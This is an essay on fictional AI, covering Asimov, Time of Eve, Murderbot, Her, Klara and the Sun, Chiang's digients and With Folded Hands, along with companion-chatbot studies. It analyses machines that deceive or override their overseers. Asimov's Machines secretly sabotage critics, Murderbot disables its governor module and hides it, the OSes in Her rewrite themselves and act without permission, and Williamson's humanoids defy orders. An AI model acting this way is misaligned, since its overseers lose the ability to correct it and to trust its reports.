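Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, has noticed small mistakes. The steel industry has produced 20,000 tons too much, a canal in Mexico is two months late, and a food plant in China has laid people off. He finds that several of the people involved belong to the Society for Humanity, a group of powerful men who dislike taking instructions from a computer. Byerley thinks they are ignoring the Machines' advice to discredit them. He plans to ban the Society and make applicants for senior posts swear they are not members.

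Calvin tells him that the Machines are making the mistakes on purpose. Shmoop's study guide, *I, Robot "The Evitable Conflict" Summary*, quotes her version of their First Law: "No Machine may harm humanity; or, through inaction, allow humanity to come to harm." People who want to abolish the Machines threaten humanity, so the Machines arrange for them to lose influence. COVE's *Isaac Asimov, "The Evitable Conflict"* describes the economic disturbances as a way to remove such threats, and Deseret News (2026) notes that the errors hit people and companies connected with the Society harder than others.

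The victims in *I, Robot*, the collection that contains both stories, suffer little harm. Rama Vrasayana loses his iodine plant to a better competitor that his region's Machine failed to warn him about, and then works for the competitor as an engineer. Francisco Villafranca, the engineer in charge of the canal, fares worse. After a cave-in, the Machine's figures indicate that he miscalculated. He insists that it gave him different figures the first time, which is probably true if Calvin is right, but nobody believes him, and he resigns rather than accept a demotion.

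The Machines also keep quiet about what they are doing. When Byerley has one of them asked about the steel figures, it replies, "The matter admits of no explanation." In Calvin's theory, the First Law requires this silence, because people would suffer if they knew that they no longer governed themselves. She makes a similar argument in an earlier story, where she says that a robot would make the best possible politician and would leave office after a decent term, since it would hurt people to learn that a robot had ruled them. She says this to Byerley, a politician she suspects is a robot.

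Nobody authorised the Machines to replace "a human being" with "humanity". The original wording protects Villafranca, but the new wording allows a Machine to ruin him for the general good. Colossus broadened its order to defend one country in much the same way, though the Machines kill nobody. Byerley is horrified, but Calvin thinks the result may be wonderful because it has ended war. She could be right about the peace, but nobody in the story can check whether the Machines judge humanity's interests correctly. The robots in Williamson's "With Folded Hands" interfere far more, under a Prime Directive to protect people.

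### The ring and the café in Time of Eve

Yoshiura wrote and directed *Time of Eve* as six online episodes in 2008 and 2009 and turned them into a film in 2010. It is set in the near future, probably in Japan, where many households own an android. Androids look exactly like people, so the law requires them to show a glowing ring above their heads, which the *Time of Eve* entry in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction compares to a halo. They are subject to the Three Laws as Asimov worded them.

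*Emancipation in postmodernity* (Nakamura, 2017), a dissertation on political ideas in anime, shows that much of the control in *Time of Eve* is social pressure on people and has nothing to do with the Three Laws. The Ethics Committee fills television and the streets with anti-robot advertising, and news programmes warn about "android-holics", people who have grown too fond of androids. Rikuo, a high school student, hears the word at home, at school and in the street, and keeps wondering whether it applies to him.

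Rikuo learns from an activity log that his family's android, Sammy, has been going somewhere without permission. He and his friend Masaki follow the trail to a café where a sign at the entrance forbids discrimination between humans and robots. Androids switch off their rings inside, so customers can't tell who is human. The door locks for a while after somebody leaves, which makes it hard to follow them out and see whether a ring comes on.

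On his second visit, Rikuo talks to Akiko, a regular who he now knows is an android. She laughs, teases him and talks fast. When he asks about her ring, she says she would break the house rule if she didn't look human. He starts to bring up the robot laws, but she changes the subject.

### What Sammy and Tex leave unsaid

At home, Sammy speaks in a flat, very polite voice, with a beep before each sentence. Early in the film she reports that the log is ready. Rikuo says he has a question, then cancels it and orders coffee. Sammy has to obey orders, but the laws don't require her to volunteer anything Rikuo hasn't asked about.

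Rikuo learns more about Sammy from Nagi, who runs the café. Sammy has told Nagi about the mother who buys her clothes, her occasional nightmares, and a boy who has stopped playing the piano, who is Rikuo himself. Sammy wants to make better coffee, and she worries whether what she is doing is right. Rikuo had noticed that the coffee at home tasted different, which made him angry at first. Once he understands that she meant well, he is a little pleased, and then embarrassed to be pleased.

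None of this breaks Asimov's laws. They cover harm, orders and survival, so a robot can worry, have preferences or keep a secret unless someone orders it to stop. Sammy's owners have never given such an order because they don't know Sammy does any of these things.

Masaki's robot, Tex, looked after him when he was small and was his best friend. Masaki's father, who works for the Ethics Committee, thought the boy was too attached and ordered Tex never to speak again. Masaki didn't know about the order, so he thought Tex had turned against him, and he has not trusted a robot since.

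Years later, Tex comes to the café to warn that it must close, and a strange man arrives soon after. Tex suddenly speaks. Nakamura explains that Tex believes Masaki is in danger, so the First Law, which ranks above the law of obedience, releases him from the father's order. Masaki, in tears, begs Tex to say what he was thinking all those years. Tex stammers that he couldn't speak and always wanted to be on Masaki's side. When the man has gone, Tex falls silent again.

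chaostangent's fan essay *Exploring Eve no Jikan (Time of Eve)* (2010) finds it hard to believe that a robot could infer from the situation that Masaki will come to harm. It also points out that "harm" could include emotional harm, and that robots trying to avoid hurting anyone's feelings would be in constant difficulty. Asimov had explored this problem in "Liar!", where a mind-reading robot tells everyone what they want to hear, makes them miserable and breaks down when Calvin confronts it.

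Emotional harm apparently doesn't count under the law in *Time of Eve*. If it did, Tex should have spoken years earlier, because his silence hurt Masaki more than anything else in the film. But what Tex finally says to Masaki does nothing to keep the stranger away. Either he bends the law slightly once he has a reason to talk, or he has decided that the boy's distress is harm after all.

Nakamura concludes that the androids have intentions and emotions, and that they seem to meet nearly all of the philosopher Daniel Dennett's 1976 conditions for being a person, such as rationality, language and consciousness. Their behaviour in the café is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Akiko says she acts human to follow the house rule, so her liveliness may just be obedience. Sammy's coffee is better evidence, because nobody at home asked her to improve it.

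No laws have changed by the end of the film. Rikuo tells Masaki that Tex will speak one day, and Masaki says that he may be right. Tex is still under the father's order, and apparently nobody in the café considers that another order might release him.

### Murderbot without its governor

The narrator of Wells's *All Systems Red* (2017) is a SecUnit, a security guard made of machine parts and cloned human tissue. A company owns it and rents it out to survey teams. A governor module in its head monitors what it does and punishes it for anything the company hasn't approved. The SecUnit, which calls itself Murderbot, has hacked this module, so it can do what it likes, and it spends as much time as it can watching soap operas.

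Murderbot keeps doing its job, though not very attentively, and pretends that the module works. If the company found out, it would take Murderbot apart. When a huge creature attacks two of the scientists it is guarding, Murderbot fights the creature off, then calms one of the survivors by showing him its human face and talking to him. The module doesn't force it to do either. The scientists begin to treat Murderbot as a person, which it finds excruciating because it doesn't like being looked at and would rather stand in a corner.

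The team then finds another survey group dead, killed by its own security units, which somebody had taken over with override modules. An attacker plugs one of these modules into Murderbot too. When Murderbot feels itself losing control, it shoots itself in the chest so that it can't hurt its clients. They remove the module and bring Murderbot back for repairs.

During the repairs Gurathin, one of the scientists, reveals that Murderbot has hacked its governor module. He has also found out that the unit killed 57 people on an earlier job. Murderbot tells the team that it had not hacked anything then. Its governor module malfunctioned, it lost control of itself, and the company installed a new module. It hacked the new one so that this could not happen again.

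The override modules worked for the attackers because a machine fitted with such a device obeys whoever controls the device. In this book, a SecUnit is most dangerous when something else is controlling it. Asimov's laws are at least part of the robot itself and protect everyone, including strangers, whereas the governor module protects the company's interests.

Murderbot gives selfish reasons for staying with the team. It wants to avoid the scrapyard, and life as a runaway would be a lot of trouble. Its behavior suggests that it also likes these people, though it would hate to admit it. They ask what it thinks, and their leader, Dr. Mensah, trusts it after she learns about the hack.

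At the end Mensah buys it and offers it a home in her own society, where it would be free but still have a guardian. It leaves without telling her, because it doesn't know what it wants yet and doesn't want anyone else to decide for it, however kindly. In later books it comes back to rescue her, and in *Network Effect* (2020) it joins a research expedition that includes her daughter. By then it can leave at any time, so Mensah can take its staying as a choice, which she couldn't do with a SecUnit whose module still worked.

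Apple's television version, created by Paul and Chris Weitz, began in May 2025 with Alexander Skarsgård as Murderbot. The ten episodes follow the first book but add a crueller step near the end, when the company takes Murderbot back and wipes its memory. Gurathin, who trusted it least, recovers and restores its memories, and he is also the one who sees it leave. Ava in *Ex Machina* faced the same threat from Nathan, but had nobody who could have restored her memories.

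### A robot that killed

*Pluto* raises the possibility that such rules fail for no visible reason. Naoki Urasawa's manga, which ran from 2003 to 2009, retells a story from Osamu Tezuka's *Astro Boy*, and Netflix released an eight-part anime version in October 2023. Robots in this world are not supposed to be able to kill people, but one, Brau 1589, has done so, and engineers who examined his mind found no defect. If they are right, the authorities can't promise that any other robot is safe. They hold Brau in an underground cell with a spear through his body, where the robot detective Gesicht visits him for advice about a series of murders. Gesicht later turns out to have killed a man too, and the police erased his memory of it.

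### Rules, inner lives and unnecessary control

Asimov accepts that robots need rules and looks for ways the rules can go wrong. In "Little Lost Robot" people weaken a rule because it is inconvenient, and in "The Evitable Conflict" the robots, called the Machines, interpret one more broadly than anybody intended. Better drafting might have prevented the first problem, but it would not have helped with the second, because any rule about harm leaves someone to decide what harm is, and the Machines are better informed than the people who would have to correct them.

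In *Time of Eve*, the laws work as intended, and nobody suffers the kind of harm they prohibit. They were never meant to govern how people treat robots, so a father can silence a robot for years with one order. The laws also make it hard to find out whether this is wrong, because a robot that has to obey will sound obedient whatever it thinks of the order.

Wells goes furthest, since her narrator behaves better without the control than other units do with it. This is a strong case against the governor module but a weaker one against controls in general, because Murderbot is a single unit and readers hear about it because it turned out well. The company could fairly ask how many other SecUnits would watch soap operas, as Murderbot does, if their modules failed. But the company is poorly placed to raise this objection, since it bought the cheap module that malfunctioned and rents its guards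 to clients without telling them about the danger.

### Decent by decree

A reader could object that Yoshiura and Wells chose to make these machines decent. Sammy wants to make good coffee, Tex is loyal, and Murderbot would sooner shoot itself than a client. Yoshiura could as easily have written a Sammy who resents the family, and the café would be a frightening place. If the machines are kind because their writers wanted them to be, the stories can't show that real machines would be kind without controls.

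The objection is weaker against Asimov. He stipulated that his robots were safe, and in the introduction to his collection *Robot Dreams* he describes the safeguards as inherent. He then uses this stipulation to show that trouble remains even if engineers manage to build a robot that can't deliberately hurt anyone. Granting them that success makes his argument stronger, but he can't show that such a robot is possible. His engineers fix the laws in the structure of the brain with mathematics that he never has to supply. Some AI companies train models on written principles, but this training doesn't guarantee that the models will follow them.

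For *Time of Eve* and *All Systems Red* the objection mostly holds. Wells does give Murderbot some reasons to care about people. It is partly made of human tissue, has watched thousands of hours of human drama, and meets clients who treat it well. These might explain why a person is decent, but a sceptic wants to know whether they would be enough for a machine, and we can't learn that from a novel.

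But Asimov also decrees how robots would behave without their constraints. Calvin says that without the First Law, the first order anyone gave a robot would get that person killed, and she offers no more proof than Wells does for the opposite. The injustice in the two later stories also depends less on the machines' good character than the objection assumes. If Tex could suffer, it was wrong to silence him for years, and it would still have been wrong if he had been bad-tempered and disliked children.

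## Her, Klara and the Sun and The Lifecycle of Software Objects: companions that are bought

Dr. Mensah buys Murderbot to set it free, but in *Her*, *Klara and the Sun* and *The Lifecycle of Software Objects*, people buy machines for company and expect to keep them. The characters worry little about disobedience. Each relationship begins with a purchase, and then the owner, the machine or both become attached. How it ends depends on who outgrows whom and who can still pay.

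### A consciousness for sale

Spike Jonze wrote and directed *Her*, which reached American cinemas in December 2013. Its protagonist, Theodore Twombly, lives in a near-future Los Angeles and writes other people's love letters for a living. He is getting divorced, plays video games alone and tries sex chat rooms when he can't sleep. In Jonze's 2011 screenplay, which may differ from the finished film in places, Theodore stops in a subway station to watch an advertisement for OS ONE, an artificially intelligent operating system. The voice-over promises that "it's not just an operating system, it's a consciousness".

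In *Her*, the installation program asks Theodore whether he is social, whether he wants a male or female voice, and how he gets on with his mother. It cuts him off as he explains that she turns everything he tells her into a conversation about herself. The companion he gets listens very well, though the script doesn't specify how the program uses this answer.

She names herself Samantha after reading a book of 180,000 baby names in two hundredths of a second. She then asks to look through Theodore's hard drive, and he hesitates before agreeing. She sorts his emails and contacts, and later sees the world through the camera of a device in his shirt pocket. Ava had only a few sessions behind glass to find out what attracted Caleb, whereas Theodore gives Samantha access to nearly everything on the first evening. Unlike Ava, Samantha isn't locked in or planning an escape.

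Ownership of an OS seems rather loose. Theodore's friend Amy becomes close to one that her husband left behind when he moved out. A woman in Amy's office is dating an OS that belongs to somebody else. A man Amy knows keeps making advances to his own OS and being turned down, so an OS can evidently refuse its customer. The characters never discuss whether it can also quit, or whether a company should be selling a consciousness.

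### What Theodore comes to need

Theodore's dependence begins with practical help. Samantha proofreads his letters, reminds him of meetings and guides him through his video game. After a bad blind date, he lies drunk in bed and tells her he fears he has already felt everything he will ever feel. She says she worries her own feelings may be only programming. He answers that she feels real to him, and they have sex by describing it to each other.

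When Theodore tells his wife, Catherine, about Samantha, she says he wanted a wife without having to deal with anything real. Catherine has a point, since he can reach Samantha whenever he likes by pressing a button. But Samantha can be a difficult partner. She is jealous of Catherine, talks him into letting a stranger act as her body for an evening, and hangs up on him after he tells her she isn't a person.

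Samantha also improves Theodore's life with other people. He signs the divorce papers and takes her on a trip with a colleague and the colleague's girlfriend. She selects some of his letters and sends them in his name to a publisher, who accepts them as a book. He is delighted, so the script spends little time on his software now acting for him without permission.

One day he calls her from work and his device displays "Operating System Not Found". He runs out of the office, falls hard in a crowded plaza, gets up and keeps running. Samantha calls back as he goes down the subway steps. She had shut down for an update and had emailed him about it.

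### The other 8,316

Theodore notices that Samantha said "we" about whoever wrote the update. He asks whether she talks to anyone else while she talks to him. She is talking to 8,316 others at that moment, and she is in love with 641 of them. When he protests that she is his, she replies, "I'm yours and I'm not yours."

Samantha argues that the heart isn't a box that fills up, and that loving others makes her love Theodore more. This is more plausible for her than it would be for a person. Someone with two lovers has to take an evening from one to give to the other, but Samantha can hold thousands of conversations at once. Theodore lost no time with her in the weeks this went on, and he didn't notice. However, she kept it from him while he was arranging his life around her. He also wanted her to have chosen him, and it is hard to say what that means when she has chosen 641 others too.

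By then Samantha has been spending time with an artificial version of the philosopher Alan Watts, which a group of OSes built from his writings. She and Watts switch to tones and static that Theodore can't follow, much as Colossus and Guardian switched to a language no human could read. The OSes wrote the update themselves, and it lets them run without matter. Soon afterwards Samantha tells Theodore that all the OSes are leaving. She compares their life together to a book she loves but now reads so slowly that she lives in the spaces between the words. She asks him to let her go, though he has no way to keep her.

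The OSes in *Her* rewrite themselves, coordinate in private and act all at once, which would make them villains in most films. When they leave, their owners lose a companion and a secretary on the same day, but the damage is mostly grief because the OSes want nothing that people have. Theodore's relationship with his OS has probably done him good, though he had no say in when it ended. Afterwards he writes Catherine an apology, this time in his own name, and sits on the roof with Amy, whose OS has gone too.

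### The voice of ChatGPT

Samantha Morton voiced the AI Samantha during filming, but Jonze replaced her with Scarlett Johansson while he was editing. Eleven years later, Johansson's performance became part of a dispute with a real AI company.

On 13 May 2024, OpenAI presented GPT-4o, a model that could hold a spoken conversation, laugh and change its tone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted only the word "her" on X that day. Many listeners thought that Sky, the ChatGPT voice in the demonstrations, sounded like Johansson. OpenAI paused Sky about a week later.

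Johansson then published a statement saying that Altman had asked her in September 2023 to voice the system and that she had declined for personal reasons. Two days before the launch, she wrote, he contacted her agent and asked her to reconsider, but the product came out before they could talk. She said she was shocked and angry at how similar the voice sounded to hers, and that OpenAI agreed to withdraw it only after her lawyers sent two letters. Altman replied that Sky's voice belonged to another actress, whom the company had cast before approaching Johansson, and that OpenAI had never intended it to resemble Johansson's. He apologised for not communicating better. The Washington Post soon reported on documents and interviews that supported his account of the casting.

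The evidence therefore doesn't show that OpenAI copied Johansson's voice. But the company had tried to hire her, and its chief executive had invited the comparison with the film. The film was an odd choice for a product launch, because its AI companions all eventually leave the customers who bought them.

### Klara in the shop

Klara, the narrator of Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun* (2021), is a companion who never outgrows anybody. She is an Artificial Friend, a solar-powered android for teenagers who take their lessons at home from tutors on a screen. Wealthier parents have their children "lifted" with a genetic treatment that improves academic ability and sometimes kills the child. Taika Waititi has directed a film version, due in October 2026.

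Klara and the Sun opens in the shop where Klara is for sale. A sickly fourteen-year-old named Josie sees her in the window and promises to come back. Klara believes her, and when another girl takes an interest, Klara deliberately gives her no encouragement. The manager lets this pass once but warns Klara that children make promises all the time, and that the customer chooses the AF (Artificial Friend), never the other way round. Josie returns with her mother, who has Klara imitate Josie's walk before she will pay.

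The reason comes out much later. Josie's older sister died after being lifted, and lifting has also made Josie gravely ill. Her mother takes her to sit for a portrait, but the artist, Mr. Capaldi, is really building an android body that looks like her. If Josie dies, the mother wants Klara, whom she bought as Josie's friend, to move into this body and carry on as Josie. Capaldi believes a machine could learn and continue everything in a person. When Klara asks what would become of her own body, the mother dismisses it as unimportant.

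### The bargain with the Sun

Klara studies Josie as the mother asks, but she would much rather save her. From the shop window she once saw a beggar and his dog lie still all day and assumed they had died. The next morning they were alive, and she concluded that the Sun had revived them. So she walks to the barn where she thinks the Sun goes to rest and promises that if it heals Josie, she will destroy a machine in the city whose smoke blocks its light.

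With help from Josie's father, Klara wrecks the machine using fluid from her head, although losing it may dull her mind. A similar machine is soon running. Klara goes back to the barn and pleads again. Days later, sunlight pours into the sickroom and Josie begins to recover. The novel never explains why.

Klara's gentleness can make it easy to miss how risky her behavior is. She destroys somebody's equipment because of a false theory about the Sun, and she won't tell Josie's father why, since she fears that explaining might spoil her bargain with the Sun. Her love for Josie makes her want the right thing but doesn't correct her beliefs. A more powerful machine with the same devotion and secrecy could do a great deal of harm.

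As Josie gets well and grows up, she needs Klara less. Klara moves into a utility room to leave space for Josie's visitors. Capaldi asks to open her up and study her because the public has become suspicious of AFs, but the mother refuses and wants her to fade slowly. Josie says a fond goodbye and leaves for college. Klara ends up in a yard for scrapped AFs, where she can no longer walk and spends her time putting her memories in order. When her old manager finds her there, Klara tells her that Capaldi was looking in the wrong place, because what made Josie special was in the people who loved her and no copy could have reproduced it.

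The family is never cruel, and Klara doesn't complain. But her contentment doesn't show whether they wronged her, since a company that sells friends to children would be unlikely to make one that resents being outgrown. Theodore still has Amy after Samantha leaves, while Klara is left with only the yard.

### Pets that need years of teaching

The owners have much more work to do in *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (Chiang, 2010). The start-up Blue Gamma sells digients, digital creatures that live in a virtual world called Data Earth and have the bodies of baby animals or small robots. A new digient knows practically nothing. It learns to see and move in about a week of running at accelerated speed, and after that people have to teach it in real time. Ana, a former zookeeper, trains the digients that serve as the company's mascots, and Derek, an animator, designs their bodies.

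Customers will only put effort into teaching digients they find appealing, so Blue Gamma breeds them for temperament as well as intelligence. When a digient seems resentful of Ana or its companions, she flags it, and the developers leave its genome out of the next generation. Derek tries to make the faces endearing without making them look like cartoons. The digients' looks help persuade customers to finish the product by teaching it at their own expense, whereas Lacia's looks in *Beatless* help to sell clothes.

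Within a year, a hundred thousand people buy digients and keep them running. The sales don't cover development costs, so Blue Gamma also charges owners whenever they make digient food. Its income therefore depends on owners staying fond of their pets.

Chiang shows early on how little the digients' experience matters when they are property. Days before the launch, a lion cub named Lolly bumps into something and swears, using a word she picked up from a trainer in the Australian office. In case the other digients have learned it too, one of the founders has the staff restore them all to their state of three days earlier, which also erases their discovery of how to roll down a hill. *Ex Machina* treats Nathan's plan to wipe Ava's memory as a threat of murder, but here the staff carry out the same operation as quality control, with some regret.

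The digients become more demanding as they mature, and customers lose interest. Blue Gamma closes, and many owners suspend their pets, which stops them without deleting them. Ana and Derek are among the few who refuse. Ana keeps Jax, who has a robot body, and Derek keeps two pandas named Marco and Polo. A LessWrong forum post, *Link fiction Ted Chiang The Lifecycle of Software Objects*, finds parts of the story implausible but notes that OpenCog, a real AI project, once planned to build an AI engine for virtual pets.

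Then Data Earth goes out of fashion. Its users move to a newer platform that can't run the digients' software, and the remaining digients have to live in a nearly empty private copy of the old world. Adapting the software would cost far more than the owners can raise. Ana and the others approach a company that wants very intelligent machines, but it is seeking a product, and the digients would have to be treated more like employees.

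Wolfe (2010), in *Gary K. Wolfe reviews Ted Chiang*, observes that stories about software minds on outdated platforms are mostly told from the software's point of view, and that Chiang is careful not to romanticize his digients. This makes them harder to love than Klara, but it also lets the reader see what Ana and Derek give up for them over many years: money, careers and relationships. Chiang's premise is that digients can't be raised with less sacrifice, because a mind that learns from experience needs time to have it.

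### Whether Marco can consent

A company called Binary Desire offers to pay for the move to the new platform. In return, it wants the right to copy the digients and sell the copies as sexual partners. It would edit the copies' reward maps, the part of the software that determines what a digient enjoys, so that the copies would like sex and grow attached to their customers. The originals would stay with their owners.

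Ana is against it. Derek is less sure, because Marco is willing. Derek has been preparing to turn Marco into a corporation, which would make him a legal person able to make his own decisions. Kara.Reviews' *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* quotes a passage in which Derek, somewhat exasperated, asks Marco whether he wants to decide for himself or have someone else decide. Marco proposes to try both, with one copy becoming a corporation and another working for Binary Desire. Copies don't bother him, since Polo is already a copy of him. Kara.Reviews finds this convincing, because people have only ever existed one at a time and a digient has no reason to share their unease about being copied.

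There are several reasons to let Marco decide. He has lived for years and can explain what he wants. The alternative is an almost empty world, so refusing on his behalf harms him too. If Derek allows Marco only the decisions that Derek approves of, making Marco a corporation changes nothing. The edit is also less strange to a digient than to a human. Blue Gamma once changed the digients' reward maps so that they could enjoy a wider range of food, and nobody thought of asking them, but people don't choose what they desire either.

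On the other side, Marco has never had a sexual or romantic relationship, so he doesn't know what he would be agreeing to. After the edit, the copy will say it is happy, but Binary Desire will have made it say so. The company that raised him also bred his line to be agreeable. He is choosing under pressure, because he and his friends need the money.

The copying makes the problem worse. The original Marco gets the new platform, and the copy does the work. If the copy is Marco, he is making a sacrifice for himself and his friends, but if it is somebody else from the moment it starts to run, he is signing away another person's life. His calm about copies doesn't settle which is true, because he has never been the copy that somebody changed and sold.

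Derek's motives are mixed as well. Ana is considering a job training another company's digients, which she hopes will help pay for the move. The employer requires its trainers to take a drug that makes them grow fond of the digients in their care. Derek, who is in love with Ana, doesn't want her to do that to her mind, so he accepts Binary Desire's offer and sells a copy of Marco, which will undergo a similar change. Ana could read about the drug, talk to people who had taken it and stop using it, but Marco's copy could do none of this, which is a good reason to think that Marco's consent was not enough. Still, Derek has no decent way of raising the money. The story ends with Ana still bringing up Jax and planning to find out with him what adulthood means for a digient.

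### People who use AI companions

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025) examines how talking to ChatGPT, a real counterpart to Samantha, affects people. Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI followed 981 people who used the chatbot for four weeks and sent more than 300,000 messages. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

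Voice users seemed at first to be less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than text users, but the advantage shrank among people who used it a lot. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness but were associated with less dependence than open-ended ones. Among heavy users, impersonal topics were associated with more dependence, though most people would probably have expected the intimate conversations to be the risky ones. Theodore's attachment in *Her* also grows partly out of impersonal tasks such as proofreading and email.

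In every group, people who spent more time with the chatbot tended to be lonelier, more dependent on it, and less social with other people. This link doesn't show that the chatbot caused the loneliness. The researchers assigned the voice and the topic at random, but participants chose how long to talk, and lonely people may talk longer. OpenAI also had an interest in the result, though the findings about heavy use reflect poorly on its product.

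A second study, *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), looked at people who had sought out a companion app on their own. It surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, and 244 of them also donated their chats, 4,363 sessions in all. People with fewer friends and relatives to rely on were more likely to use the chatbots for companionship. Those who did so reported lower well-being, particularly if they used the service intensively, confided a lot in it and had little support from other people. Again, we can't tell from the survey whether the companionship use or the lower well-being came first.

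Theodore fits this picture when he installs OS ONE, because he is lonely and has been avoiding his friends. He fits it less well afterwards, because Samantha gets him seeing people again and he grows happier for months. The studies report tendencies across hundreds of people, so some users may do as well as he does. But Samantha has no apparent reason to keep him talking, while Blue Gamma has one, as does any company that earns more when its customers stay longer.

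The studies also leave out the loss of the companion, which all three stories treat as the hardest part. Real users experienced something like this loss in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many people protested that they had lost a friend, and the company restored the old model to paying customers within days. Neither the users nor GPT-4o had outgrown the other, as Samantha outgrew Theodore and Josie outgrew Klara. The users were closer to the digients' owners, who were still attached to something that a company no longer wanted to run.

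## With Folded Hands and the Culture novels: people in the care of machines

In this last case, machines run everything and mean well. Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" appeared in the July 1947 issue of *Astounding Science Fiction*. Its robots, called humanoids, look after people so thoroughly that people have nothing left to do. In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which began with *Consider Phlebas* (1987), vastly intelligent machines called Minds run a whole civilisation, and most of its people enjoy themselves. People have no power over the machines in either world, but unlike Colossus, these machines don't need to threaten them.

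### The humanoids come to Two Rivers

In "With Folded Hands", Underhill sells clumsy household robots called androids in the small town of Two Rivers. On his way home, he finds a new shop with a sleek black humanoid in the window. Inside, an identical one greets him by name and tells him it is time to discuss closing his business. The name plate on its chest reads "To Serve and Obey, and Guard Men from Harm". The humanoids call this their Prime Directive, a term that *Star Trek* later made famous. Schlock Value's *"With Folded Hands" by Jack Williamson* (2021) reports that the story contains the term's first known use in science fiction.

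One great brain on Wing IV, a planet 109 light-years away, controls all the humanoids. The next day, one of them asks Underhill to sign over his property in exchange for its service. He refuses, but later that day one of his salesmen phones to quit, because his own new humanoid has told him he doesn't have to work any more. The humanoids have made a large deposit at the bank, which stops lending to Underhill. Distressed, he drives through cross traffic on the way home, and a humanoid stops him. It says that driving is too dangerous for people and that every car will soon have a humanoid driver. It adds that police will be unnecessary once the humanoids supervise everybody completely. At home, another humanoid is waiting to take his hat, because his wife, Aurora, has accepted a free trial.

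The humanoids' protection then extends into the home. Schlock Value lists opening doors, shaving and hobbies among the things they forbid. Underhill's daughter, who was going to be a musician, gives up because the humanoids play so much better. Aurora has no cooking or cleaning to do and no children to look after. People become miserable, and the humanoids treat them with brain surgery. According to Troynovant's *Perfect Servants*, the surgery removes the wish to rebel and even the memory of having rebelled.

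### How the directive leads there

The humanoids work as designed and are open about their purpose, whereas the Machines in Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" steer the world in secret. Each step they take follows from their directive to guard people from harm. Work tires and injures people, cars kill them, and razors cut them. A hobby can end in an accident or a disappointment. People with nothing left to do are unhappy, and if unhappiness counts as harm, the humanoids have to remove that too. The directive doesn't specify how much harm people may risk for something they value.

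The word "obey" fits the humanoids' behaviour less well. When Underhill orders one out of his office, it finishes its business before leaving, and nobody can get a razor back by asking for it. Asimov's Three Laws explicitly rank protection above obedience. Williamson's slogan lists both without ranking them, but the humanoids act as if protection came first. They could have put obedience first and let a man shave when he told them to. Their inventor had reason to prefer putting protection first, because a robot that always obeys will also obey a murderer.

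### Sledge's device and the ride home

The inventor, Sledge, is a sick old man who has rented the apartment over Underhill's garage. On Wing IV he discovered rhodomagnetism, an imaginary force that works instantly at any distance, and other people used it in a war that ruined the planet. He then built the humanoids to keep people safe. He made their central brain tamper-proof so that nobody could turn them into weapons. The same protection keeps him out, just as the defences around Colossus keep out Forbin. Sledge has been running from the humanoids for nearly fifty years.

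In Two Rivers, Sledge and Underhill secretly build a device to stop the brain on Wing IV, but it fails when they switch it on. Sledge is badly ill, and according to Writing Atlas' *With Folded Hands*, the humanoids force him to accept their help to get medical care. Sledge is much healthier when Underhill visits him in hospital. The humanoids say a brain tumour had made him believe he was their creator and had to fight them.

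The humanoids' account could in principle be true. But Sledge described rhodomagnetism to Underhill before any humanoid mentioned it, so he certainly knew the technology, and the story gives readers little reason to doubt the rest. After the operation, the one person who could have disputed the humanoids' account no longer can. The operation also leaves every patient satisfied, so a patient's approval afterwards is no evidence that it was right.

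On the drive home, the humanoid beside Underhill notices him shaking and asks whether he is unwell. Underhill replies that he is perfectly happy under the Prime Directive and adds, "You won't have to operate on me," an answer reprinted in Galaxy Press' *The Story Behind Jack Williamson's With Folded Hands*. Then he sits with his hands folded, because he has nothing left to do. He is lying about being happy, because anybody who admits to being unhappy risks surgery. The humanoids want people to be happy, but this threat means they can no longer find out how people feel by asking.

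### Tyranny or technology

Williamson told McCaffery (1991), in *An Interview with Jack Williamson*, that he wrote "With Folded Hands" just after the Second World War, when the atomic bomb had made people fear that well-meant inventions could have terrible results. He traced the story's emotional force to his early childhood on an isolated ranch, where adults kept trying to protect him from danger. He wasn't against technology, and said that people had probably lost too much of their old optimism about it and would have to work out how to use it.

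Libertarians have read the story as a warning about government. The Libertarian Futurist Society gave it a Hall of Fame award in 2018. *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*, Stoddard's appreciation for the society, treats the story as part of a conversation among science fiction writers about robots. In a comment on the Galaxy Press page, a reader who knew Williamson recalls suggesting the political interpretation to him. According to the reader, Williamson seemed shocked and said the story was about the danger of misused technology.

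If this recollection is correct, Williamson's summary doesn't quite fit his own plot. Sledge made the humanoids impossible to misuse, and for the same reason nobody can correct them. The libertarian reading fits better because it concerns a power that people can't refuse. But the people in a government can change their minds or lose office, and the brain on Wing IV can't.

### What the Minds run

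The Culture has about thirty trillion people, most of whom live on Orbitals, ring-shaped artificial worlds three million kilometres across. Banks describes this society in *A Few Notes on the Culture*, an essay that K MacLeod posted to an internet newsgroup for him in August 1994. Every starship has a Mind, which is to the ship roughly what a brain is to a body. On an Orbital, an AI at the central Hub, often a Mind, runs or helps run transport, factories, maintenance and communications. Machines far too simple to be conscious do the drudgery, so that no thinking being has to.

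People in the Culture don't need money or jobs, though some supervise factories because they enjoy it. They live for three and a half to four centuries, can change sex, and have glands that release drugs on command. They may also refuse the machines' help. The technology could keep them alive, but most eventually die because the Culture regards death as part of life. Others choose immortality or have themselves stored and woken centuries later. The humanoids in "With Folded Hands" would be unlikely to let people make such decisions themselves.

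A scene in *Consider Phlebas* shows the same contrast on a smaller scale. Fal 'Ngeestra is one of very few humans whose intuitions about events can compete with a Mind's calculations, so the Culture values her advice in its war against the Idirans, a religious warrior species. She is recovering from a leg she broke while climbing. A drone, a robot with roughly human intelligence, keeps her company and fusses over her, but it leaves her free to climb, which the humanoids would never have allowed.

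### Votes, departures and slap-drones

Anyone in the Culture may call a referendum on anything, and each citizen, human or machine, has one vote. Only those affected vote on local matters. When the Culture had to decide whether to fight the Idirans, ships and habitats voted separately. The minority that opposed the war declared itself neutral, and part of it never rejoined the Culture. This Peace faction still has millions of ships and hundreds of Orbitals.

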